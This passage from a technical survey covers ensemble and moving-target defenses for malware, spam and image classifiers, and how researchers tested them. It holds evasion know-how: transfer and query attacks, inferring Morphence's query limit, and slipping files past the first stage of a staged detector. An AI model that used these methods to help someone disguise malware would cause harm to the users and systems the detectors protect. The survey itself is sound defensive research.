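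All ten models classify each incoming image, and Morphence returns the answer of the most confident one. Amich and Eshete expect the models trained on attacks to be more confident about evasive images and the others about ordinary ones. When the pool reaches its query limit, Morphence replaces it with ten new models.

They argue for retiring the whole pool because an attacker who guesses how many models it contains could work out from the pattern of answers which model responds to which input, making the pool a fixed target again. They also considered refusing to answer suspicious users, but thought this would turn away too many legitimate ones.

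The limit can't be as low as the defender likes, because new pools take time to train. If K pools are ready, each query takes t seconds and a new pool takes G seconds to make, the query limit Q has to satisfy

K × Q × t > G

Suppose a pool takes ten hours to make, a query takes a hundredth of a second and five pools are ready. The limit must then be about 36,000 / (5 × 0.01) = 720,000 queries per pool, or two hours of constant use. The five pools would run out after ten hours, when only one new pool would be ready. From then on, each pool would have to last ten hours, because over the long run a defender can't replace pools faster than it can train them.

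Amich and Eshete tested Morphence on 5,000 handwritten digits and 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They made five pools of models in advance and used each for 1,000 images. The table compares how many images Morphence and a single fixed model trained on attacks classified correctly. The photograph results are for pools in which nine of the ten models had that training.

| Attack | Digits, fixed model | Digits, Morphence | Photographs, fixed model | Photographs, Morphence |
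|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 99.0% | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| FGSM | 42.4% | 71.4% | 36.6% | 38.8% |
| C&W | 0% | 97.8% | 1.3% | 40.9% |
| SPSA | 59.4% | 97.8% | 59.1% | 62.8% |

The strong C&W result probably has little to do with replacing models. C&W searches for the smallest change that fools a model, and the attacker in this test knew the base model but not the copies that classified the inputs. Such small changes rarely fool a different model. When Amich and Eshete made C&W images using a substitute model, even an undefended fixed model classified 97.0% of the digits correctly.

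SPSA is a better test because it queries Morphence itself and uses the outputs to adjust the image. Against it, Morphence did much better than the fixed model on digits but only slightly better on photographs.

Amich and Eshete also measured carry-over directly by running SPSA against the first pool alone, then trying the successful images on the four later pools. About 13% of these images still worked on digits, compared with about 79% on photographs. The digit figure may be based on few images, since SPSA seldom succeeded against Morphence on digits.

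Some design choices affected how well attacks transferred between models. In pools of four models, attacks transferred least when two or three had trained on attacks, and more when all four had. Larger random changes to the weights generally reduced transfer, up to the point where retraining could no longer restore a copy's accuracy.

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022), a later version, first measures how far an image is from the training data. It then sends unusual images to the models trained on attacks and the rest to the ordinary models, which are more accurate on clean images. The paper reports that this improved on the original system. In a malware detector, this routing could give attackers a reason to make their files look typical, since typical files would go to the less robust models.

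### DeepMTD and its agreement check

*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) presents fMTD, later renamed DeepMTD, a similar system for devices such as driver-assistance cameras. Carmakers install the same model in every car, so an attacker can buy one car, extract the model and design a road-sign sticker that fools every car. With DeepMTD, each car makes its own models.

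In DeepMTD, a car makes copies of its factory model, typically 20, by randomly changing the model's weights and retraining it. Every copy classifies each image, and by default DeepMTD treats any disagreement as a sign of attack. It can then use the majority's answer or ask the driver. The car makes new copies when its computer is idle, for example while an electric car charges overnight, and each new copy can replace the oldest one.

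Retraining an altered copy of a model required 11 to 18 passes through the training data, compared with 22 to 44 for training a model from scratch. A small computing board took about 45 minutes to make 20 copies of a model for reading road signs.

Song and colleagues tested the system on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and more than 50,000 images of German road signs. They made C&W images that always fooled the factory model. The same images fooled a newly trained model of the same design 6.7% of the time on digits, 17.3% on photographs and 7.2% on road signs. DeepMTD detected about half of the attacks when it used three copies of the model and more than 90% when it used 20. Its majority answer was right for about 98% of the evasive photographs and road signs when the weight changes were large enough. It did less well on digits, although models trained from scratch resisted nearly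 every attack.

The agreement check also produced false alarms. With 20 copies, the strictest setting flagged more than 20% of ordinary photographs. On road signs, a setting with 4% false alarms stopped nearly all the attacks, assuming that the driver always answered correctly when asked about a flagged sign. The driver would be asked about one in every 25 ordinary signs. At the same rate, an email provider with ten million legitimate messages a day would have to review 400,000 of them.

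DeepMTD would probably also work less well for spam or malware. Song and colleagues found that when an attack fools several new models, the models often give different wrong answers, which makes the attack easier to notice. A security classifier can only mislabel a malicious file as benign, so all the models that the file fools will give the same answer.

Their attacks were also weak in that they used the C&W setting that pushes an image only just past the decision boundary. They found that larger changes transferred better, which may help explain why 17% of attacks transferred on photographs here, compared with 79% in the Morphence test. They also built every attack against the factory model, so the results don't show how well an attack on one generation of copies would work on the next.

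If the defender regenerates models during idle time, an attacker learns little about whether the defender has noticed anything. However, a mail server may never be idle, and an attacker could keep it busy. Amich and colleagues consider it safer to renew the pool at a set limit than to wait for idle time.

### Earlier work on spam and malware filters

Richard Colbaugh and Kristin Glass of Sandia National Laboratories had tried moving-target defenses on security classifiers several years before. Their paper *Predictive Moving Target Defense* proposes two kinds of defense, one that predicts how attackers will adapt and one that makes the filter harder for them to predict.

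Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013), in *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, describe a moving-target defense in which the defender randomly divides the features into groups, trains one filter on each group, and switches between the filters so that the attacker doesn't know which is active. The filters vary more than Morphence's copies do because no two filters share a feature.

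They also proved that the defender should choose the next filter uniformly at random if attackers adapt well or if all the filters are equally good. This choice remains nearly optimal when these conditions hold only approximately. Favouring the best filter would give a skilled attacker more time to study it. Vorobeychik and Li's later finding for targeted attacks is consistent with this result.

Colbaugh and Glass (2013) report in *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries* that the method outperformed standard fixed defenses in case studies of two security applications. But switching among a permanent set of filters doesn't get rid of old evasions. A spammer who has beaten five filters can keep one template for each, or combine the edits into a single message that beats all five.

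Another of their findings suggests why evasions might still work after a model is replaced. They tracked the five most important features in each of six collections of spam, phishing and malware over time. In 28 of the 30 cases, the feature's values in malicious inputs moved towards those typical of benign ones. An attacker who makes an email look more like real mail has probably made it harder for the next filter to catch too, unless that filter checks something else.

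### How often to replace

A simple calculation shows how the interval and the carry-over rate work together. Suppose an attacker needs T days to find an evasive input, and the defender replaces the model every R days, where R is longer than T. Let c be the carry-over rate. After a replacement, the attacker's old input still works with probability c, which covers the whole interval. Otherwise the attacker searches for T days and has a working input for the remaining R − T. On average, the attacker holds a working input for this share of the time:

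c + (1 − c)(1 − T/R)

The next table assumes that the search takes two days.

| Model replaced every | Carry-over rate 0.8 | Carry-over rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99% | 95% |
| 7 days | 94% | 77% |
| 2.5 days | 84% | 36% |

With a carry-over rate of 0.8, the attacker has a working input most of the time, even if the defender replaces the model every two and a half days. A defender who replaces models weekly would gain more by lowering the rate to 0.2 than by replacing them more often.

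These figures are only illustrative. They rest on the assumptions that every search takes the same time and begins as soon as the old input fails, and that the attacker learns nothing from one model that helps against the next. In practice, later searches will often be shorter. In the power-grid simulations from 2026, detection fell as attackers collected more readings, even though the defense kept changing.

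The calculation also assumes that the attacker has only one input to carry over. If they have ten, and each independently has a 20% chance of surviving a replacement, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With a new model every two and a half days, the attacker would then hold a working input 91% of the time instead of 36%.

The search may also take far less than two days. Xu and colleagues' program took about 16 minutes per file to evade PDFrate. At a carry-over rate of 0.2, weekly replacement would leave that attacker without a working file for an average of about 13 minutes a week. To reduce the share of time the attacker has a working file to 36%, the defender would need a new model every 20 minutes. The program had access to PDFrate's scores and could submit unlimited files, so a defender who restricts both might gain more from slowing the search than from replacing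 the model.

An attack that works for only a small share of the time can still do a lot of harm. A spammer with a working template can send a million emails in an hour and may not care that the template stops working the next day.

Frequent replacement might still persuade some attackers to give up. *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* analyses moving-target defenses as a game and proves that one defender strategy makes a rational attacker stop playing. Suppose a two-day search for an input that evades the model costs as much as the attacker would earn from using the input for four days. If the input stops working whenever the model is replaced, weekly replacement leaves the attacker five days to use it, and the search is profitable. Replacement every four days leaves only two days, and the search loses money. But if replacement is still every four days and the input has a 0.8 probability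 of surviving each one, it works for 18 days on average, and the search is very profitable.

### Routine retraining

Most spam filters change anyway, because their operators retrain them on recent mail. *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes how early spam used subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which simple filters could catch. Spammers then began to disguise their text, and they keep changing it as filters improve. A filter that never learns from new samples will gradually miss more spam, so retraining is worthwhile even if it doesn't confuse attackers who probe the filter.

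Retraining also moves the decision boundary, but often not by much. Suppose a provider retrains filter A every month on the past year's mail. Each training set shares eleven of its twelve months with the previous one, so the points for each feature will be nearly the same. The scam email without "prize" and with a matching reply address scored 4, one point below the threshold. If the new filter gives capitals 1.1 points instead of 1, the email scores 4.1 and still passes. To block it, the new filter would have to raise the combined score of the email's three remaining features by a full point.

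Amich and Eshete measured this effect on pools of four models, none of them trained on attacks. They altered the weights of each copy and retrained them all on the same images. On photographs, 84% of the SPSA attacks that fooled one copy also fooled another. Retraining each copy on its own shifted or rotated images lowered this rate only to 78%. On digits, the rate fell from 52% to 40%. The random changes to the weights made little difference on photographs, presumably because retraining on the same data made the copies similar again.

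Retraining helps much more if the new data includes the evasive inputs. If users report the edited scam and the provider adds many copies of it to the training data, the filter can learn to catch that template. Other edits may still get through, and the template keeps working until the reports arrive. A defender can't always keep repeating this. Khasawneh and colleagues' hardware detector stopped working after seven rounds.

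Switching to a different kind of detector can lower the carry-over rate much further, but the direction of the switch matters. Xu and colleagues' results for the two PDF detectors imply a carry-over rate of 0.4% for a defender who replaces PDFrate with Hidost, but 78% for one who replaces Hidost with PDFrate. If a defender alternated between the two, the old PDFrate evasions would also work again each time PDFrate returned.

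An attacker who knows roughly how the defender trains new models can also prepare for a replacement. The attacker could train several copies and look for changes that fool all of them, as Nasr and colleagues did with Gmail's file-type model, and might then have a working file ready before the next model goes into service.

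## Testing against an attacker who expects several models

Many of the best results for ensembles and moving-target defenses come from tests against attacks that weren't designed for them. A real attacker may suspect that a system uses several models and prepare for that, so a defender should test a new system against attacks designed for several models.

A good test plan specifies what the attacker knows and includes both transfer and query attacks. The tester submits the same inputs many times, reports false positives alongside evasion rates, and also runs every attack on a single well-trained model for comparison. Leaving out any of these steps can make a weak system look strong.

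### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a static attacker, who uses existing methods without knowing about any defense, from an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defense works and designs the attack for it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adds that the adaptive attack should come after the defender has settled every detail of the system. If the defender then changes the system because of the results, the tester needs a new attack.

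When testing a pool of models, the tester should assume that the attacker knows the models, their features, the voting rule or the probability of each draw, and what triggers a replacement. The defender can reasonably expect to hide only the next random draw and any secret key. The tester should also state whether the attacker sees scores or only labels, how many queries they can make, and which features they can change. An evasion rate of 20% would be worrying if attackers had only ten queries, but quite good if they had a million.

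Testing weaker attackers as well shows how much the defense gains from secrecy. Rashid and Such tested one attacker who saw only the detector's labels and another who also had its training data. Neither knew that the target contained several models, although the strongest attack allowed for that possibility. A fully informed attacker would probably do better than either of them.

### Ensembles that passed weak tests

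Researchers in image recognition have repeatedly found that an ensemble did well only because the attacks used to test it weren't designed to beat it. Warren He and colleagues studied three combinations of defenses, one of which used three detectors of altered images under the any-vote rule. Fooling the unprotected classifier took an average change of 0.11 on their scale for the size of a change. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18, which was still too small for a person to see.

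Their cross-evasion table helps to explain why the detectors added so little. It names each detector after its lead author.

| Images made to evade | Also evade Gong | Also evade Metzen | Also evade Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Images made to evade either of the other two detectors nearly always evaded Feinman's as well. A tester who used only images made to evade Feinman's would have missed this and thought the three detectors had little in common.

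Another combination used specialist classifiers, each trained on a few classes of image, and treated disagreement among them as a warning. An attack by He and colleagues fooled it on every test image, with every classifier that could vote for the wrong answer doing so. The changes to the images were 81% larger than those needed to fool a single classifier, but still small.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defenses and got past all of them. Nearly all of the original papers had included some kind of adaptive attack, so the problem was no longer that researchers skipped this step, but that they did it badly. One of the defenses was an ensemble trained to make its members' outputs differ. Tramèr and colleagues started from the original test and improved it one step at a time:

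| Change to the test | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original test, with 10 small adjustments per photograph | 48% |
| Adjustments three times as large | 26% |
| 50 adjustments | 20% |
| 250 adjustments | 10% |
| Three attempts per photograph | 7% |
| A very different attack on the remaining photographs | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

Most of the drop came from running the original attack properly. The original paper listed many attacks, but several were closely related and tended to fail together.

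A second ensemble's accuracy under attack fell from 57% to under 5%. Its code combined the members' outputs in a way that made the attacker's gradient numerically unstable. The original results included a warning sign, nearly 40% accuracy even when the attacker could change every pixel by half its full range. That is enough to turn any photograph plain grey, so a working attack should have succeeded almost every time. A malware tester can run a similar check by removing the limit on the number of changes. If the detector still catches many files, the tester should find out whether it relies on features the attacker can't change or whether the attack is broken.

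The third ensemble took a majority vote of three networks, two of which stored their numbers with very low precision. A simple attack on the average of the networks' outputs cut the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5%. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the original tests couldn't show that these defenses worked, not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

Random draws cause a different problem for testers, because the usual test can miss attacks that would often succeed. Suppose an attacker can move an input by one unit, which is just enough to cross model A's boundary to the north or model B's to the east. The usual test follows the average of the two models' losses, so it may move the input north-east, about 0.7 units in each direction, and fool neither model. Moving it one unit north would have fooled A and succeeded in half of the draws.

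Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that the usual test can fail in this way and wrote an attack that works through the models one at a time, keeping each adjustment only if the pool's average accuracy doesn't rise. They tried it on pools of two networks built by Pinot and colleagues' method. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a single network trained on attacks classified 45.7% of photographs correctly under attack. The random pool classified 61.1% correctly in the usual test but only 40.7% against the new attack. Pools also did worse than single networks with four other network designs and on three other image collections.

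They also drew at random from three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate on images made to fool either of the others, so their cross-evasion table looked excellent. If each image fooled only the network it was made for, the random draw would be right about 58% of the time ((0 + 87 + 87) / 3). The new attack cut the random draw's accuracy to 14.9% because it looked for changes that fool several networks at once. So a cross-evasion table can reveal that a pool is bad, but a good table isn't enough to show that the pool is safe.

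### Choosing the attacks

For transfer attacks, the tester should build substitute models at least as varied as the defender's. Rashid and Such used a decision tree, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine as substitutes, and submitted a file to the real detector only if it had fooled three of the four. On the two Android datasets, this strategy evaded most defenses at least 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for strategies that used only neural networks.

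Nasr and colleagues randomly chose the number and size of the layers in their substitutes for Gmail's file-type model, and kept only designs that were at least 95% accurate. This works well against a single network of a known general type, but a pool that mixes trees and networks requires substitutes of both kinds.

Query attacks need a separate test because results for finished files understate the threat. When McFadden and colleagues used a substitute with the same features as the target but a different design, finished files evaded the target 44.7% of the time, while the attack program evaded it 87.4% of the time with up to twenty queries. The program evaded the target more often than the finished files did after about two queries, so testing only finished files may be insufficient even under a strict query limit.

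The tester should also include some simple attacks, because in Alevcan and colleagues' tests the single-step attack transferred better than the ten-step one. For each file, the tester should then count only the attack that worked best, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. Two attacks that each beat 50 of 100 files might beat the same 50 or all 100 between them, but their average success rate is 50% either way.

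Systems that replace their models need to be tested on samples newer than their training data. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) updates its detectors with samples from one month and tests them on the next, in five steps from July to December. It also lets the attacker make larger changes than the defender trained for. Rashid and Such instead split their data at random, so their detectors could learn from apps newer than some of those in the test. This probably made the detectors look more effective than they would be in use.

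### Submitting the same input again

Rashid and Such measured the repeat evasion rate by submitting each evasive file 100 times. A rate below 100% shows that the detector varies its answers to the same file. However, an average of 50% could mean that every file passes half the time, or that half of the files always pass and the rest never do. Resubmitting a file helps the attacker only in the first case, so testers should publish the rate for each file, or at least the spread.

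With a randomized detector, it's also worth resubmitting the files that fail, because a file with a one-in-ten chance of passing will usually fail its first test.

### False positives and the single-model comparison

The tester should compare evasion across systems at the same false-positive rate and use enough benign files to measure that rate. In Rashid and Such's tests of false positives, benign files made up at most 45% of the queries, or about 450 per 1,000. One false alarm among 450 files is a rate of 0.22%, more than twice a 0.1% limit.

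The comparison model should be trained on evasive inputs, because an undefended model is too easy to beat. In *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025), the attacker had full knowledge of each defense, including any component that detects evasive files. Attacks that changed at most ten features evaded five of the detectors more than 90% of the time, typically with only four changes. The rates were 23%, 36% and 51% for three detectors trained on evasive samples.

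If an ensemble can't beat its best member, the defender would do better to run that one model. The intrusion-detection ensembles that Alatawi tested would have failed this check, since two of their members did better alone.

### Four moving-target defenses on malware

Rashid and Such (2023) ran the broadest published test of this kind. They compared DeepMTD, Morphence, MTDeep and their own StratDef with the majority rule, the any-vote rule (which they call veto voting) and a single neural network trained on evasive files. Both voting systems used the same models as StratDef.

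They used two Android datasets, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and one Windows dataset, SLEIPNIR, each with equal numbers of benign and malicious samples. The attacks started from about 230 malicious samples per dataset. On Android the attacker could add some features and remove others, but on SLEIPNIR it could only add features.

| Attack | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, labels only: average evasion | 56% | 12.9% | 50.3% |
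| Transfer, labels only: highest | 96.3% | 42.3% | 96.1% |
| Query, labels only: average | 72% | 69% | 90.3% |
| Query, labels only: highest | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Query, with training data: average | 84.6% | 91% | 79.6% |
| Query, with training data: highest | 99% | 94% | 100% |

The transfer rates count only files that had already beaten the substitutes, so 96.3% is the share of those files that also passed the real detector, not the share of all malware that an attacker could disguise. The first figure may be more useful to an attacker who wants to avoid failed attempts.

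Attackers also needed few queries. A query attack that used only the classifier's labels beat most defenses in fewer than 100 queries on average on the Android datasets and fewer than 150 on SLEIPNIR. When the attacker also knew which features are common in benign files, the average fell below 80 on DREBIN. For the transfer attack, the attacker collected at most about 1,500 labels to build substitute models, but on the Android datasets the attack worked about 40% of the time with only two labels.

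Against the defenses that varied their answers, transfer attacks often worked better when the substitute models were trained on the detector's own labels than when they were trained on the full training dataset, even though there were fewer of those labels. Rashid and Such think this is because the labels reflect how the detector behaves, while substitutes trained on the full dataset may overfit. Keeping the training data secret would therefore not have protected these systems much.

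Reusing one set of changes on many files worked far less well, with average evasion rates of 20% on DREBIN, 4.7% on SLEIPNIR and 3.3% on AndroZoo, so attackers mostly had to tailor their changes to each file.

### Why most of the defenses failed

On this malware data, the best strategy MTDeep could calculate was to use the same network every time. That can happen when one network does at least as well as the others against every attack on the defender's list. The defender then has to train several networks but ends up with a defense as predictable as a fixed detector.

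DeepMTD makes new models only when the system is idle, and its verdicts barely changed during the tests. Its agreement check was also poorly suited to malware. Rashid and Such used 20 copies and accepted a verdict if more than 60% of them agreed. With only two possible labels, the check raises a warning only when 8 to 12 copies vote malicious, so an attacker who fools 13 copies gets a benign verdict.

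Morphence replaced its models after 1,000 queries in this test, but the attacker could work out that limit. Rashid and Such submitted one file up to 10,000 times and found that its verdict differed between about 3,000 and 5,000 queries and again between 7,000 and 8,000. The shorter period lasted about 1,000 queries, so the limit could be no higher than that. Most attacks needed only around 100 queries, so an attacker who knew the limit could finish several before the models changed. On a busy service, other users' queries would make the limit harder to work out.

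The repeat evasion rates confirmed that most of these systems moved little. The rate was 100% for every defense except StratDef, which averaged 95% on DREBIN, 65.4% on AndroZoo and 53% on SLEIPNIR under the transfer attack.

### What held up better

StratDef resisted transfer attacks best overall. On AndroZoo, the strongest transfer attack that used only labels evaded it less than 1% of the time, and on SLEIPNIR the attacker who had the training data couldn't evade it at all. But query attacks succeeded against it on both datasets, and its repeat evasion rate there was still about 54%. It also resisted query attacks only on DREBIN, where an attacker who saw only labels evaded it about 20% of the time.

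The any-vote rule did about as well on DREBIN, and no transfer attack evaded it on SLEIPNIR. However, it had a much higher false-positive rate than most other defenses, and Morphence had a similar problem. Rashid and Such didn't adjust the systems to the same false-positive rate, so some of this apparent robustness probably comes from flagging more files of every kind.

The single network trained on evasive files did as well as most of the moving-target defenses against transfer attacks on DREBIN, and better than most on AndroZoo. That network, DeepMTD, MTDeep and majority voting all offered little protection against query attacks.

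Rashid and Such recommend moving-target defenses whose answers actually change, and pools that mix different types of model instead of several neural networks. They advise against letting users' queries alone trigger changes to the system, and say designers should assume that settings such as query limits will leak. They also recommend storing past queries so that the system can detect a series of similar files and respond.

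The last of these seems most valuable to me, because query attacks did the most damage and none of the four defenses could detect one in progress. Varying the answers helps less if the attacker can resubmit a file.

### Attackers who combine methods

An attacker who expects several models may also use several attacks. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, tested six Android malware detectors against 26 attacks, using 800 malicious apps from each of two datasets. Their strongest attacks applied four methods to each app and kept the most damaging result. One version repeated this for up to five rounds, each starting from the previous result. The final version added a method that makes an app resemble typical benign ones.

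The table shows the share of malicious apps caught by three of the detectors. All three had trained on evasive apps made with the same four methods.

| Apps and attack | One network | Ensemble | Ensemble with more diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, no attack | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Drebin, best of four methods | 71.1% | 71.0% | 79.6% |
| Drebin, repeated | 65.1% | 38.3% | 52.8% |
| Drebin, repeated, with imitation | 63.1% | 36.1% | 51.0% |
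| AndroZoo, no attack | 98.8% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| AndroZoo, best of four methods | 42.3% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| AndroZoo, repeated | 29.8% | 59.6% | 72.8% |
| AndroZoo, repeated, with imitation | 19.1% | 36.5% | 30.1% |

On Drebin, the plain ensemble caught at least 81.8% of apps when each of the four attack methods was used separately. Detection fell to 71.0% when the attacker chose the best method for each app, and to 38.3% when the attacker repeated the process. Testing each method only on its own would have greatly overstated the ensemble's robustness.

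Against the repeated attacks, the ensemble did much worse than the single network on Drebin and much better on AndroZoo. But on AndroZoo the two ensembles wrongly flagged 4.3% and 3.7% of benign apps, compared with 2.1% for the single network, which may explain part of their lead.

Li and Li's explanation is that an ensemble helps when its members are already fairly robust. They prove that if the members' errors tend to go in the same direction, the ensemble's squared error is at least the best member's error divided by the number of members. If all the members are weak, the ensemble's error has no upper limit.

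They also sent their 800 altered Drebin apps to VirusTotal. Nearly all of the original apps set off at least 24 scanners, while most of the altered ones set off fewer than 25. Some well-known scanners missed many of the altered apps, and others were barely affected. Every altered app set off at least one scanner, so an any-vote rule across all of VirusTotal's scanners would still have caught them all, but it would also have raised every scanner's false alarms.

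### Feature lists and working programs

Rashid and Such altered the feature lists that describe programs, not the programs themselves. They undid any change that Android's or Windows's rules seemed to forbid, and they argue that an attacker could make the remaining changes to real software. They call this only a minimum check that the malware would still work.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) explains why the difference matters. A program determines its list of features, but an attacker can't necessarily build a program for every list, so some lists that evade a detector may correspond to no working malware. However, the paper points out that attackers can alter almost any feature a detector reads from a file by adding useless material to the file, so the restriction may not protect the defender much.

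Li and Li built altered apps and checked ten of them in a phone emulator. Two of the original apps wouldn't run there, which left eight. Of the altered versions of those eight, three ran, two installed but failed to run, and three wouldn't install. Eight apps are too few to correct the published evasion rates, and an attacker with better tools could probably repair some of the failures. But if roughly half of the altered files are broken, tests on feature lists overstate the threat considerably. A tester who can't build every altered program should at least build and run a random sample, and report how many still work.

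## What it costs to run several models

A defense that does well in tests may still be too slow or too expensive to use every day. Some of the work grows with the number of members, N, and some of it the members can share. It also matters whether every member votes or the system draws one at random. With five members, the work divides like this:

| Work | All five vote | One of five answers |
|---|---|---|
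| Extracting features from a file | Once per feature set | Once |
| Running models | Five times | Once |
| Memory | Five models | Every model that might answer |
| Labelling new training files | Once | Once |
| Training | Five times | Five times |
| Setting thresholds, watching for drift | Each member and the combined vote | Each member |
| Releasing and withdrawing updates | Each member, plus a new test of the vote | Each member |

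### What the members can share

Extracting features often takes longer than making the prediction. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, needed about 0.26 seconds to extract standard features from a Windows file without running it, and 8.1 seconds to run it in an emulator and record its behaviour. By contrast, a small tree model in *EGAMA-RC* (2026), which looks for malware in snapshots of a computer's memory, made a prediction in about 0.005 milliseconds and took up 0.3 MB. (That figure leaves out the steps that decide what happens to the file next, which the paper didn't time separately.)

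Five small models that use the same features therefore take little longer to run than one, but they are also the most likely to share weaknesses. A model that analyses a program's behaviour uses different evidence, but adds about eight seconds per file.

The number of models an ensemble can run depends on how much traffic it must handle. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) allows 100 microseconds for each network connection, so that one processor core can handle 10,000 a second. Its detectors took between 8.6 and 37.3 microseconds, so eleven copies of the fastest or two of the slowest would fit within the limit. Language models are much slower, so an ensemble can include fewer of them. In *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, they took 31.5 of the roughly 42 seconds spent on each file, and the system needed about 4.5 seconds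 without them.

If the members run in parallel, a vote takes as long as its slowest member, but the operator still has to run all of them. Rashid and Such sent more than 1,000 queries to each defense in their StratDef tests. Voting took much longer than drawing one model and used the most memory, with one member needing over 0.7 GB. StratDef took about as long as a single model and saved memory by loading only the models it might use. However, its game-based strategies used at most 30% of the pool against the strongest attacker, so some of the memory saving came from using fewer models, which also left the attacker fewer to beat.

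Training time follows the same pattern. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on about 600,000 files. One tree model took roughly seven hours, all but four minutes of it spent extracting features. Four more tree models using the same features would add about 16 minutes. Five neural networks of different designs, which learn directly from a file's bytes, took 59 hours in total. For the next update, the tree models need features only from the new files, while the networks have to be trained from scratch again.

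Training on evasive files takes far more computing time. *EXE-Bench* left it out because the fastest published method had taken 5.7 days to make three passes over fewer than 300,000 files. Training five members this way, one after another, would take about four weeks. Since this training helped more than voting in several of the tests described earlier, a defender with limited computing power may do better to use it on one strong model.

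### Running one model first

Suppose five models cost the same to run and share no work. Running all of them on every file costs 5 units. The defender can instead run one model on every file and the other four only on the files it finds doubtful. If those make up a share u of the total, the average cost is

1 + (N − 1) × u

With five models and 5% of files in doubt, that is 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 units, a saving of 76%.

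The saving is much smaller if the models share their features. If feature extraction takes 0.9 of each unit and prediction takes 0.1, running all five models takes 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.4 units, and the staged system takes 1.02. A defender might as well run all five then, because staging has a serious drawback.

The first model is again a fixed target. An attacker who gets a confident benign verdict from it doesn't have to evade the other four. If 30% of attack files get that verdict, at least 30% get through, however good the other models are. Gmail scans files in stages because running its most advanced detectors on every file would be too slow and expensive. Nasr and colleagues attacked the file-type model, which runs near the start of that process.

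Ponte and colleagues measured the trade-off on OBELISK, a staged detector they built. OBELISK first compares a file with signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. A tree model then examines the file without running it. Finally, an emulator runs the file, and a neural network classifies it from the emulator's report. In the standard version, a file that the tree model classifies as benign still goes to the emulator. Most ordinary files therefore pass through every stage, and the average file takes at least four seconds.

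Other versions also accept a file as benign if the tree model's confidence is high enough, which made them about ten times faster. One of these used a neural network trained on only 3,373 of the 67,611 emulator reports, chosen because the earlier stages had low confidence on those files. It still caught about 96% of ordinary malware with a false-positive rate of about 1%.

The standard version was the most robust to attack in nearly every test. In the version with only 3,373 reports, the attacker could often succeed by evading the tree model alone, and the neural network stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. A stricter cut-off for classing files as benign worked better, and with it the best version with reduced training data lost less than 10% of detection on average compared with the standard one. The attacks targeted only the first two stages, so an attacker who could test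 files against the whole system would do at least as well.

The attacks also slowed OBELISK down by making files larger and sending more of them to the emulator. According to the published timings, a file that reaches the emulator takes about 32 times as long as one the tree model classifies without it. An attacker might exploit this by sending many doubtful files at once, although the researchers left that question for future work.

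A defender could make the first stage less predictable by also sending a random 5% of the apparently benign files to the other four models. In the example with five separate models, this raises the compute from 1.2 to about 1.4 units. The other models would examine only one evasive file in twenty, which is little help against an attacker who needs a single file to get through. But in a campaign of 100 evasive files, there is a 99% chance that the other models examine at least one. The defender could also choose the first model at random, which adds no predictions but requires keeping all five models in memory.

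Adding stages doesn't always save money. *CASHEWS* (2026) tests language models at finding malicious software packages, using either a single call or a series of stages designed for older, weaker models. The staged version had a lower miss rate with most models (6.6 percentage points lower with GPT-5 nano), but it cost three to eight times as much. The paper concludes that newer models have made much of the staged design unnecessary.

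### Labels, thresholds and releases

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* identifies labelling as the main obstacle to regular retraining, because either an expert has to take each new program apart or a sandbox has to run it. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reports cutting labelling costs by up to 90%, with results comparable to full retraining. Its method selects the most informative files for labelling and automatically gives some of the others provisional labels. Members can share labels, so the amount of labelling needn't grow with N, but any wrong label then affects all of them.

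An operator can also retrain less often. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) retrained four types of model only when the incoming data had changed noticeably. They trained substantially fewer models than with retraining at regular intervals, and accuracy was similar. They counted models rather than computing hours or labels, so the saving in money is unclear. For a moving-target defense, though, retraining less often gives attackers longer to study each model.

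A model's threshold needs checking even when the model still ranks malicious files above benign ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a tree model trained on three months of Windows files, with a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of benign files. Over the next eleven months, its ranking remained almost perfect, but its false-positive rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62%, about six times the target, in another.

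With several members, any of the thresholds can drift like this. Drift is harder to spot in a randomized detector because a member that answers one query in a hundred takes a hundred times as long to produce the same number of alerts as one that answers every query.

A careful operator releases a new model in stages. The new model might first run beside the old one without affecting decisions, then answer a small share of queries, and finally take over, with the old version ready to be restored. Replacing each of five members separately every month means 60 such releases a year. Each release changes the combined vote, so the operator has to test the members together as well as alone. If a release takes four days to reach everyone, some users still have the old model on the fourth day, regardless of the replacement schedule. Going back to an old version also brings back the evasions that worked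 on it.

### CloudAV

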